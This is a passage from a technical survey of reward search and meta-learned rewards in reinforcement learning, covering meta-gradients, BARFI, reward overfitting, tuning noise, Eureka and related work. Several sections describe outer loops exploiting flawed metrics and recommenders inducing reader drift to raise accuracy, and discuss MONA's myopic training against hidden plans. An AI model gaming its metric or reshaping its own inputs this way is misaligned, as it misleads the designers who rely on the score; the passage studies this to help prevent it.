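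Subtracting the average score of 1.1 from each result removes the error in this case. An episode with A then contributes 0.25 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.025, and the average is the correct −0.0125. The 2018 agents had a network that estimated expected scores, which makes this kind of subtraction possible. Averaging over many episodes before multiplying and collecting a fresh episode also help, but require more data. In this example, a more accurate gradient is worse for the designer, because the error happened to favour the intended action.

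One advantage of a short horizon is that the reward can follow the current learner's needs. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that alternate between matches, where the metric is available, and practice, where it isn't. The meta-gradient adjusts the practice reward according to its effect on match performance. In one test, an agent earned a point each time it carried rubbish from the left end of a corridor to a bin at the right end.

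Rajendran and colleagues froze the policy at two stages and trained the reward until it stopped changing. For a beginner, the reward was higher towards the bin. After 200 matches, when the agent could make one delivery, the reward was highest at the left end when the agent carried no rubbish, which encouraged it to go back for more. Because the policy was frozen, this is better evidence than the capture-the-flag agents gave that beginners and more advanced agents need different rewards.

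### Rewards for a whole lifetime

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the original measure of the optimal reward problem, the agent's score over its whole life. Each life began with a random policy and a new task, and could last hundreds of episodes. The agent trained its policy on the learned reward alone. A recurrent network, which has memory, computed that reward from the agent's entire history, including all past task rewards.

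Differentiating through a whole life would mean going back through thousands of updates, so the method stops after a fixed number. To make up for this, another recurrent network estimates how much the agent will score in the rest of its life, though errors in this estimate carry over into the correction. An episode that loses points but yields useful information can then count in a reward's favour.

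The tests took place in four small grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faced | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | A hidden goal, in a new place each life | Visiting new places until it found the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects with new values each life, B never positive and C never negative | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one |
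| Key-Box | The same values, but in boxes that need a key | Fetching the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Loosening its habits shortly before each swap |

In the last world, the learned reward for the agent's current habit turned negative a few episodes before the values changed. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted quickly after the change. In Key-Box, agents that trained on the metric never learned to open a box. These comparisons show what a reward can store, but they favor the learned reward, which drew on many earlier lives, while the standard methods started from scratch.

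When Zheng and colleagues removed the history from the reward network's input, performance fell. Scoring single episodes instead of whole lifetimes also lowered performance in three of the four worlds. In those three, an agent has to accept a poor episode to find out what an object is worth.

The learned reward in Empty Rooms stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, because every life in training had exactly one goal. A standard novelty reward kept the agent exploring even after that. But in a world with a second, better goal, the learned reward would presumably keep the agent from finding it. The learned reward contains implicit assumptions about the training tasks that may not hold in other tasks.

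Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward from Random ABC to learners it had not been developed for. Some had left and right, and up and down, reversed, some had four extra diagonal moves, and some used Q-learning instead of the training algorithm. The reward helped in all three cases. It depended on where the agent went, and the goal was still to reach the best object, however the controls worked.

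They compared this with two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. One of them, RL², did better than the learned reward under the original conditions because its agents already knew how to move around. Both policy-transfer methods did poorly when the controls were reversed. A reward takes longer to affect behaviour because an agent has to learn from it, but it can be useful to more kinds of agent. However, the test used small grids with a familiar layout and familiar objects.

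Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, tested lifetime rewards on a simulated robot arm. They avoided meta-gradients by treating the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives out, and trained it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the learner's score. This requires no second derivatives and works with any learner, but the signal is probably noisier because the method does not use information about how a reward leads to an update. The paper does not measure this trade-off.

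Each new learner had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. In the reaching, door-closing and button-pressing tasks, learners with the learned reward succeeded much more often than those with a detailed hand-written reward. The learned reward worked as well for new object and goal positions as for those used in training. It still improved the learners on types of task not used in training, but their success rates were far lower than on the training tasks.

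The outer loop had selected for the hand-written reward, but Pappalardo and colleagues tested the agents on whether they succeeded at the task. The results therefore show a gain beyond a higher hand-written reward. Few reward searches include even this simple check.

### Using a designer's hints

Designers often have an idea of how an agent should solve a task, such as by staying close to a known good controller. They can add this hint as a shaping reward, but a bad hint can ruin training. Potential-based shaping limits this risk but also restricts which hints designers can use. In bilevel shaping, an outer loop instead adjusts how much influence the hint has. In 2020, Hu and others proposed learning a weight for the shaping reward so that the trained agent does well on the original reward. Bahrpeyma notes that no theorem guarantees that this method preserves the optimal policies.

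Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, gave the outer loop more freedom. If h is the hint, their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

$$r_\eta(s,a)=\eta_1(s,a)+\eta_2(s)\,r(s,a)+\eta_3(s)\,h(s,a)$$

The weight η₃ can differ from state to state, so the search can keep a hint where it helps and cancel it elsewhere. The method also learns the agent's discount factor. If θ\*(η) is the policy at the end of training, the outer loop maximizes

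$$J(\theta^{*}(\eta))-c\,\gamma_\eta$$

The constant c sets a penalty on a high discount factor. With a low discount factor, an agent can do well only if the reward shows almost immediately which actions are good. The penalty therefore steers the search towards rewards that give quick, useful feedback.

BARFI addresses short-horizon bias by differentiating the end point of training instead of a single update. Let Δ(θ, η) be the change that one update makes to the policy. When training has converged, Δ is zero. If η then changes slightly, θ\* must move just enough to keep Δ at zero. This condition gives the implicit gradient:

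$$\frac{d\theta^{*}}{d\eta}=-\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\eta}$$

The formula does not involve the path that training took, so the program need not store it. The two-action example shows the difference once we add a mild pull back towards θ = 0. Without that pull, any positive reward for A would push θ up forever and training would have no end point. With a pull of 0.1θ, the update is Δ = p(1 − p)η − 0.1θ. At η = 0, the derivative of θ\* with respect to η is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. If only A scores on the metric, the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, ten times the one-update value. Differentiating through ten updates gives about 0.41.

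With the trick, the implicit gradient is −0.125. A longer horizon pushes the search more strongly away from the intended action, because the metric has the same flaw at every horizon.

The implicit gradient is also inexact. It assumes that training has converged, which rarely happens completely. Gupta and colleagues typically ran only 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, each time continuing from the previous policy. The inverse in the formula is too large to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a short series. These shortcuts are reasonable if small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the final policy.

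They tested BARFI with good and bad hints in CartPole, where 500 is the highest score, and MountainCar, where an agent scores 1 for reaching the top of a hill:

| How the agent used the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added it unchanged | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based form | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
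| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The good CartPole hint rewarded the agent for copying a controller that works, and the bad one rewarded it for doing the opposite. BARFI lost a little performance with the good hint but avoided a collapse with the bad one. The figures for the potential-based form are less informative than they seem, because most of these hints depended on the agent's action, which the original theorem doesn't allow. In the modified form, a hint can change sign, so a good hint may discourage good actions and a bad one may encourage them.

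In a grid world, Gupta and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and an extra 50 for entering the centre. An ordinary agent circled around the centre to collect the extra reward, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. BARFI learned a negative weight there, and its agent went on to the goal.

These tests all treat the original reward as correct. Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified if adding it changes which policies are best under that reward. A hint that corrects a mistake in the original reward also meets this definition. Suppose a designer who knows about the trick adds a hint of −0.5 for action B, and the agent trains on this hint alone with a weight of 1. The meta-gradient for the weight is about −0.006. The search will reduce the weight and, if it runs long enough, make it negative, which would reward the trick.

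The largest experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes close to this situation. In HalfCheetah, the original reward was for forward movement, and the hint was a penalty for using large torques. When they quadrupled the penalty, ordinary agents failed to learn, while agents trained with BARFI still learned to run. This is a success if the penalty was simply too large. But if the designer had raised it to protect the robot's joints, the search would have overridden a real preference. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the penalty in the task metric.

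### Learned update rules and work since 2025

A learned reward leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but meta-gradients can also change the algorithm itself, as in some of the best-known recent results. *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (Wang, Ye and Liu, 2019) took a step in that direction. It kept the metric's rewards but replaced the discount factor with a network that takes a whole episode as input and sets the weight of each later reward. The derivation is the same as for a learned reward. With these new weighted sums of rewards, the value of a state no longer follows from the value of the next state, so algorithms such as Q-learning may not work.

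Pappalardo and colleagues compared a learned reward with a learned advantage function, which gives the algorithm a direct measure of how good each action was. The advantage function did slightly better overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the comparisons. In 2025, Oh and others at Google DeepMind used meta-gradients to discover a complete update rule from the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed hand-designed ones on the Atari benchmark. This is strong evidence that meta-gradients work at scale, but the rule determines how an agent learns from rewards and does not supply a new reward.

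Recent work on learned rewards has focused on reducing the computation the gradient requires and making it more reliable. The implicit gradient involves a Hessian, a table of second derivatives that has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* avoids the Hessian. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) compares the theoretical guarantees of such methods. For two earlier methods, from 2023 and 2024, it lists bounds on the number of outer-loop steps but not on the number of samples, the more important number when each step requires many episodes. With better bounds, a designer would know how much simulation it takes to get close to the best value of J.

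A designer who suspects a flaw in J can inspect a learned reward more easily than a learned update rule. The reward assigns a number to each situation, and the designer can plot those numbers, as Zheng and colleagues did for their grid worlds. In the two-action example, the designer could see that the reward for the intended action had turned negative. A learned update rule could make the same agent prefer the trick without producing a number like this to check.

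## 2020 to 2023: how an outer loop exploits a metric that stays fixed

An outer loop can raise the measured score in four ways without a matching gain in what the designer wanted. The metric may omit something the designer cares about, so that a flailing humanoid beats a graceful one. A candidate may win because its test episodes happened to go well. The winning reward may work only with the learning algorithm and settings used in the search. Or the outer loop may favour agents that change the data they will meet later, an effect the inner loop ignored. Each problem needs its own check. Retesting, for example, exposes a lucky winner but not an incomplete metric, because the flailing humanoid will score well in every retest.

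### What the metric leaves out

If a metric omits an outcome, the search gives that outcome no weight. A driving metric that counts progress but not passenger comfort will favour hard acceleration whenever it saves time. A metric can also include the right outcomes but weight them badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested for this by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

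For the remaining two, they asked how much risk of a crash the reward function would accept. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −5. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability *p* of arriving satisfies

$$0=10p-5(1-p)$$

which gives p = 1/3. On a 10-kilometre route, that means two crashes for every arrival, or one crash per 10 kilometres. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

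Researchers used these functions to train cars, but the same test applies to a task metric. Under the invented scores above, a car that arrives 40 percent of the time and otherwise crashes averages 1, so a reward search using those scores would prefer it to a car that stays parked. More test drives would measure that average more precisely but wouldn't change the preference.

### When the luckiest candidate wins

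Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidate rewards, and every one produces a robot that succeeds half the time. The search runs each robot for 50 episodes. A typical robot succeeds in about 25, but some do better by chance. On average, the highest-scoring robot succeeds in just over 36, or about 73 percent, although it is no better than the others.

If *n* equally good candidates succeed with probability *p* and each gets *m* test episodes, the expected best score is roughly

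$$p+c_n\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The number c_n grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is about 1.54 for ten candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. With a true success rate of 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Candidates | Test episodes for each | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 57% |
| 32 | 512 | 55% |

The last row uses the numbers from *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), which scored each of 32 agents over 512 episodes and reported the highest average. Running ten times as many episodes reduces the error by a factor of only about three, so testing every candidate precisely takes a lot of computation.

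The search can also miss good candidates by chance. If one of the 1,000 robots has a true success rate of 60 percent, the search will choose it only about 4 percent of the time. If the search retests the 100 highest-scoring robots on 500 new episodes each, it will find the better robot about half the time, but the total number of test episodes doubles. The winner's second score will still be slightly too high, because the search used it to choose among the 100 robots. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of episodes that was not used to choose any robot.

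According to *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), common methods for tuning a learner's settings assume that scores are exact, or nearly so, and many return the best setting observed. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how much this hurts in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. They reanalysed large collections of tuning runs to check whether each run had discarded a setting that did better on new data than its final one. Among runs in which tuning brought a noticeable gain at some point, about 60 percent had not. In about 10 percent, the final setting was no better than the starting point.

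### Fresh seeds in reinforcement learning

The problem is probably worse in reinforcement learning, because the same reward can produce a good agent in one training run and a poor one in the next. Suppose a search trains *K* agents on each reward, with different seeds, and tests each agent for *M* episodes. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{KM}$$

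The first term comes from differences between trained agents, and the second comes from chance in the test episodes. When only one agent is trained per reward, as in AutoRL, running more test episodes shrinks only the second term.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, showed how large the effect of the training seed can be. They tuned learning settings on one or more seeds, then trained new agents with the best settings on fresh seeds. In Acrobot, an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and in Pendulum it balances a single one. They used random search, an evolutionary method called DEHB and PB2, a version of PBT that chooses new settings with a statistical model. Lower scores are better:

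| Task and search method | One tuning seed | Then on fresh seeds | Three tuning seeds | Then on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 71 | 341 | 76 | 381 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305 | 354 | 301 | 411 |
| Acrobot, random search | 78 | 137 | 88 | 99 |
| Pendulum, DEHB | 112 | 151 | 125 | 145 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 78 | 841 | 133 | 171 |
| Pendulum, random search | 89 | 168 | 151 | 159 |

On Acrobot and Pendulum, the search that did best on the tuning seed found less reliable settings. DEHB found the best settings for the Acrobot tuning seed, but they did almost five times worse on fresh seeds, while random search found slightly worse settings that held up much better. On Pendulum, PB2 had the best tuning score and by far the worst result on fresh seeds.

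Tuning on three seeds instead of one helped all three methods on Pendulum but only random search on Acrobot. With five or ten seeds, results often became worse again. Eimer and colleagues suggest that settings that work on many seeds are harder to find, and their searches had a budget of only ten full training runs. Extra seeds make each score more reliable, but a search must still try enough candidates to find a good one.

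These experiments tuned settings such as the learning rate, not rewards. But the outer loop also chooses a reward's weights by training an agent, so the same error can occur with rewards. It apparently did with the reward schedules evolved on seed 42.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) had already described this problem in a search that tuned a logic-puzzle solver on one puzzle with one seed per trial. The search quickly reached the best score on the seed used for tuning, but the gain did not carry over to new seeds. In reinforcement learning, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two tasks and then compared algorithms on six. The conclusions varied a lot even with 100 seeds for choosing the settings, and varied more with three.

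Eimer and colleagues recommend that researchers use separate seeds for tuning and testing, and report both sets. A designer who changes the search after seeing the test scores has tuned on the test seeds and needs new ones.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) followed a similar rule in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They used PBT to tune the training settings of eight copies of a model, with separate questions for training, for deciding which copies to replace, and for reporting results. On one set of puzzles, the replacement decisions used only 229 questions, so the score of a copy that solves half of them has a sampling error of about three percentage points. The method therefore copies another model's weights only when the gap in scores exceeds a threshold. When the gap is smaller, it may still change the weaker model's settings.

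### A reward that suits one learner

Even a carefully measured reward may work well only with the learner that the search used. The theory of the optimal reward problem allows for this, because it defines the best reward for a particular agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how much the choice of learner matters. Let V_A(r) be the average score on the task metric when learner *A* trains on reward *r*. In their definition, a reward r₁ is overfitted to *A* if another reward r₂ does worse with *A* but better on average across a wider range 𝒟 of learners:

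$$V_A(r_1)>V_A(r_2),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_B(r_1)\right]<\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_B(r_2)\right]$$

Booth and colleagues returned to the 2009 grid world with the hungry and thirsty agent, kept its metric and its four-number rewards, and shortened the episodes to 200 steps. They built 5,196 rewards from nine possible values, excluding those that obviously taught the wrong behaviour. They trained ten Q-learners on each reward, then repeated the training with other discount factors and learning rates.

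In a second comparison, Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. For each algorithm, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
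| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two learners rank a pair of rewards in the same order 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise, because ten training runs give only an imperfect measure of each reward, and even two rankings made with the same learner would not match exactly.

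The largest differences are too big to be noise. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents on it with each of two discount factors. The agents were fed on about 94,000 of 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 13,000 with 0.99.

Another example from Booth and colleagues shows both luck and overfitting. They picked out a reward because it scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C in the original ten runs. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real but shrank by almost half.

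The best reward also depended on the learning algorithm in most comparisons. PPO and A2C were an exception, because both did best with the task metric itself as the reward. A designer who searched for a reward for Q-learning and then switched to PPO could therefore have done better using the task metric instead.

This evidence comes from one small grid world, so the low correlations may not hold in other tasks. One of Sorg's rewards, for example, transferred between two grids when the agent stayed the same. But Booth and colleagues' results show that a high score from one learner is weak evidence that a reward will help another. Knox and colleagues see a similar risk in training length, because they suspect that designers often tune a reward with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer.

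### What expert designers got wrong

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if the resulting agent ranked in the top ten. They tried about four rewards each on average. All but one used shaping rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone.

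Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68 percent) overfitted their reward, meaning that one they had tried earlier did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One designer tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

The 68 percent figure needs careful reading because Booth and colleagues replaced each designer's own algorithm and settings with standard versions, while the bonus depended on the designer's own combination. Designers who tuned the reward to that combination were pursuing the contest's goal. Tuning it this way is a mistake only if someone reuses the reward with another learner, for example to compare algorithms.

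A more basic problem was that 53 percent of the final rewards were invalid in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each reward and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as often as possible. 83 percent of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners.

One designer chose these values:

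| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can eat for only about ten steps on average before thirst returns, and must then walk back thirsty and hungry. Over the 28 steps, it earns about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7, or 0.13 a step.

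Of the designers, 83 percent described rewards as ratings of how good each situation was. Only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, even though the agent maximizes their total.

### What carries over to automated search

The problem of overfitting a reward to the learner also applies to automated search, which usually scores every candidate with one learner. The comparison of 5,196 rewards was itself close to an exhaustive search. Booth and colleagues suggest that methods such as AutoRL, which fix the reward before choosing the network, could do better by searching for both together, because the best reward may depend on the network.

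The designers' mistake of rating situations one by one matters less in a search, because a reward that leaves the agent at the water will score very low on the metric. But if every test layout places food and water in adjacent corners, the search can select a reward that fails when they are farther apart, as many of the designers did.

A searched reward, like the one that kept Sorg's short-lived agents away from fish, may also suit a limited agent even though it is invalid in Booth and colleagues' sense. Such a reward needs retesting on the metric whenever the agent gets more time or a better learning algorithm.

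People still write the task metric, so they can repeat their mistakes there. If the designer who chose the values above used their sum as the task metric, an automated search would look for the agent that is best at staying beside the water. Reward search already makes the separation that Booth and colleagues recommend, which is to define the reward once as a statement of the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

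### Changing the data instead of improving the predictions

A metric can also rise because the agent makes its own task easier. A news recommender can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, but also by driving away readers whose choices are hard to predict or by narrowing the interests of those who remain. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning programs do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own future inputs.

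Designers often want such a shift. A walking robot should move itself into good positions, and a collision alarm should make collisions rarer. But for the recommender, the designer might try to prevent the shift by using a myopic learner, which optimizes only the current prediction or reward. Sacrificing accuracy now to make readers easier to predict later would still raise the long-run score, but this incentive is hidden from a myopic learner. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to see whether adding an outer loop would reveal it.

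The first test is a prediction problem. At each step, the program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended predictions give an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A program that always predicts 0 for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second is less accurate on the second number, but its error is only about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 because the first number is then always zero.

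The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or defect. Here, the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting gives it 1/2 more reward now than cooperating, but reduces its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 at each step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, because Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether a myopic agent stays myopic.

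The inner and outer loops push in opposite directions. Let *q* be the probability that the agent cooperates. The inner loop treats the previous action as given, so an increase in *q* of 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.05. If the agent keeps the same *q* over many steps, however, its previous action was also cooperative with probability *q*, and its average reward is

$$q-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{q-1}{2}$$

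Increasing *q* by 0.1 now raises the average by 0.05. An outer loop that compares agents after they have played for a while can therefore favour cooperators, even though each agent's learning algorithm discourages cooperation.

### What happened when PBT was added

The myopic learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but they often failed with PBT, especially in large populations and when copying was frequent. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. A large population is more likely to contain an agent that happens to cooperate a lot, which PBT then copies. Frequent copying gives the inner loop less time to undo the change.

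The agents sometimes cooperated even when PBT compared them after every step using only the latest reward, a horizon no longer than the inner loop's. This is possible because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is more likely to be receiving the higher rewards that follow cooperation.

For example, suppose all five agents in a population cooperate and receive 0, and then one starts to defect. It receives 1/2, so another agent copies it. At the next step, the copy receives 1/2, while the original defector receives −1/2. If both continue to defect, both soon receive −1/2, less than the 0 that the three cooperators receive. Defection spreads only briefly because the penalty arrives soon enough for PBT to replace the defectors with copies of cooperators.

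Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In one, a different outer loop maximized the sum of the rewards over several steps. It produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step, so optimizing over a longer horizon is enough by itself. In the other, which used myopic Q-learning with no outer loop, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time because their value estimates reflected the correlation between past and present actions. This happened only when the agents started with a particular memory and a cooperative previous action. An outer loop is therefore not the only way to reveal a hidden incentive.

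### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts what the reader will click and puts one article at the top. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return. Seeing an article also makes a reader more interested in that type. The recommender's task metric is the accuracy of its predictions.

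The experiment compared groups of 20 recommenders trained with and without PBT, and repeated the comparison 20 times. PBT compared the recommenders within a group every ten steps. Recommenders trained with PBT became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers changed faster and readers' interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. PBT produced less drift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more drift above it. Weak recommenders apparently gained more from learning to predict, while strong ones could also gain from readers becoming easier to predict. Tests on weak recommenders alone would have suggested that PBT reduced drift.

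The model is crude, and its readers change because Krueger and colleagues built it that way. The results also depended on assumptions, such as the mix of readers changing faster than their interests. The experiment shows that an outer loop can increase this kind of drift under a fixed accuracy metric, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real news site.

### Why this matters for reward search

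PBT did not search for rewards in any of these experiments. It tuned the learning rate in the two small tests, and in the recommender it only copied network weights. The unwanted behaviour spread because PBT copies network weights. It also copies them when it searches for rewards, so the same effect can occur there.

A reward search can also reveal the incentive more directly. Suppose the training reward in the prisoner's dilemma includes a bonus η for cooperating. Cooperating then changes the agent's immediate reward by η − 1/2. If η is greater than 1/2, even a perfectly myopic agent will learn to cooperate, and its average score on the original game will rise from −1/2 to 0. A search that scores agents by that average will therefore select such a reward, even if it trains every agent from scratch and copies no weights. Krueger and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the result follows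 from their payoffs.

The risk is smaller when every test starts fresh. A simulated humanoid cannot make its next test easier, because the simulator resets it to a standard position. The risk is greater for a system that learns continuously from people, such as a recommender, because a candidate's actions affect the data the search uses to evaluate it.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. Cooperating no longer raises a learner's score relative to the others, so PBT is less likely to select for it. In the Cleanup game, selection by individual score discouraged cleaning for much the same reason, but there the designer wanted cooperation.

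In both small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The method works best when there are more copies of the environment than steps between rounds of copying, so that no learner returns to an earlier environment before PBT compares the learners.

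Context swapping failed in the news recommender. It did not noticeably reduce the drift that came with PBT, and without PBT it mostly made learning harder. The method relies on the copies of the site remaining similar. They all started with the same readers, but the drift that swapping is meant to prevent gradually made their readers different, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

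Context swapping also discourages all investment in the future, including kinds the designer would welcome. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) places context swapping among methods that change the training environment to remove an agent's incentive to control part of the world. The paper notes that Krueger and colleagues don't explicitly separate the parts an agent may influence from those it should leave alone. The designer of a recommender, for example, might want it to leave readers' political interests alone but be happy for it to teach them how to use the site.

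Researchers have since used myopic training as a safety method. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent can learn plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but gains nothing from a hidden plan that pays off later. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that if a designer trains many such agents and keeps the ones with the best long-run scores, this selection could favour the plans that the training was meant to discourage.

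## From 2023: language models as authors of candidate rewards

Niekum's genetic programming changed reward programs at random, and AutoRL could only adjust terms that engineers had already written. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to propose candidate rewards, while keeping the rest of the search largely the same. A language model can read the simulator's code and a description of the task, write a reward program with suitable variables, and revise it based on training results.

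### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this work. Their method used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, in these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. The code contains no reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns the total reward and, separately, the value of every term in it.
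3. Each function that runs without an error trains one agent with PPO, and the program measures the agent's task metric.
4. For the highest-scoring candidate, the program records the metric and every reward term at intervals during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate with its training record and writes 16 revised rewards.

After five rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring candidate from all rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task took up to 400 training runs. They then trained five new agents on the final reward to evaluate it.

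The training record contains information that earlier searches ignored. If a humanoid reward's term for upright posture stays at 0.99 throughout training while the robot barely moves, the final score shows only that the reward is poor, but the record shows that the agent is no longer learning anything from the posture term. GPT-4's instructions allow it to rescale, rewrite or drop such a term. When Ma and colleagues reduced the record to the task metric alone, the average normalized score on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than 32 first attempts.

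The Eureka paper reports that its rewards beat those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83 percent of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks. The comparison used the best of five Eureka searches per task against a fixed expert reward, which favored Eureka, although the PPO settings had been tuned for the expert rewards. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the expert rewards, much as Sorg's best reward for a short-lived agent reversed the designer's ranking of worms and fish.

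A language model can also draw on the task description, which may express the designer's intention better than the metric does. In one of the 29 tasks, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The metric counts a success when the kettle's spout comes within 0.05 units of the bucket, even if no water lands in it. GPT-4 may well write a reward term for tilting the kettle, but the search favors that term only if it also helps bring the spout close.

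The description and the metric can conflict. In the DoorOpenInward task, the official description is about closing an open door, but the metric requires a large distance between the door handles, which suggests that the door should end up open. The search will select for the metric, however GPT-4 interprets the description. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task metric may not match human intent, and they also tried replacing it with written human feedback.

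### Keeping more than the latest winner

Eureka bases each round on the best candidate from the round before, so after a bad round it continues from a worse reward than the search has already found. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the five highest-scoring rewards from all rounds and prompts the language model in three roles. The Explorer receives the best reward and one other from the pool, and proposes terms that neither contains. The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that dominates the others. The Evolver combines parts of two rewards from the pool.

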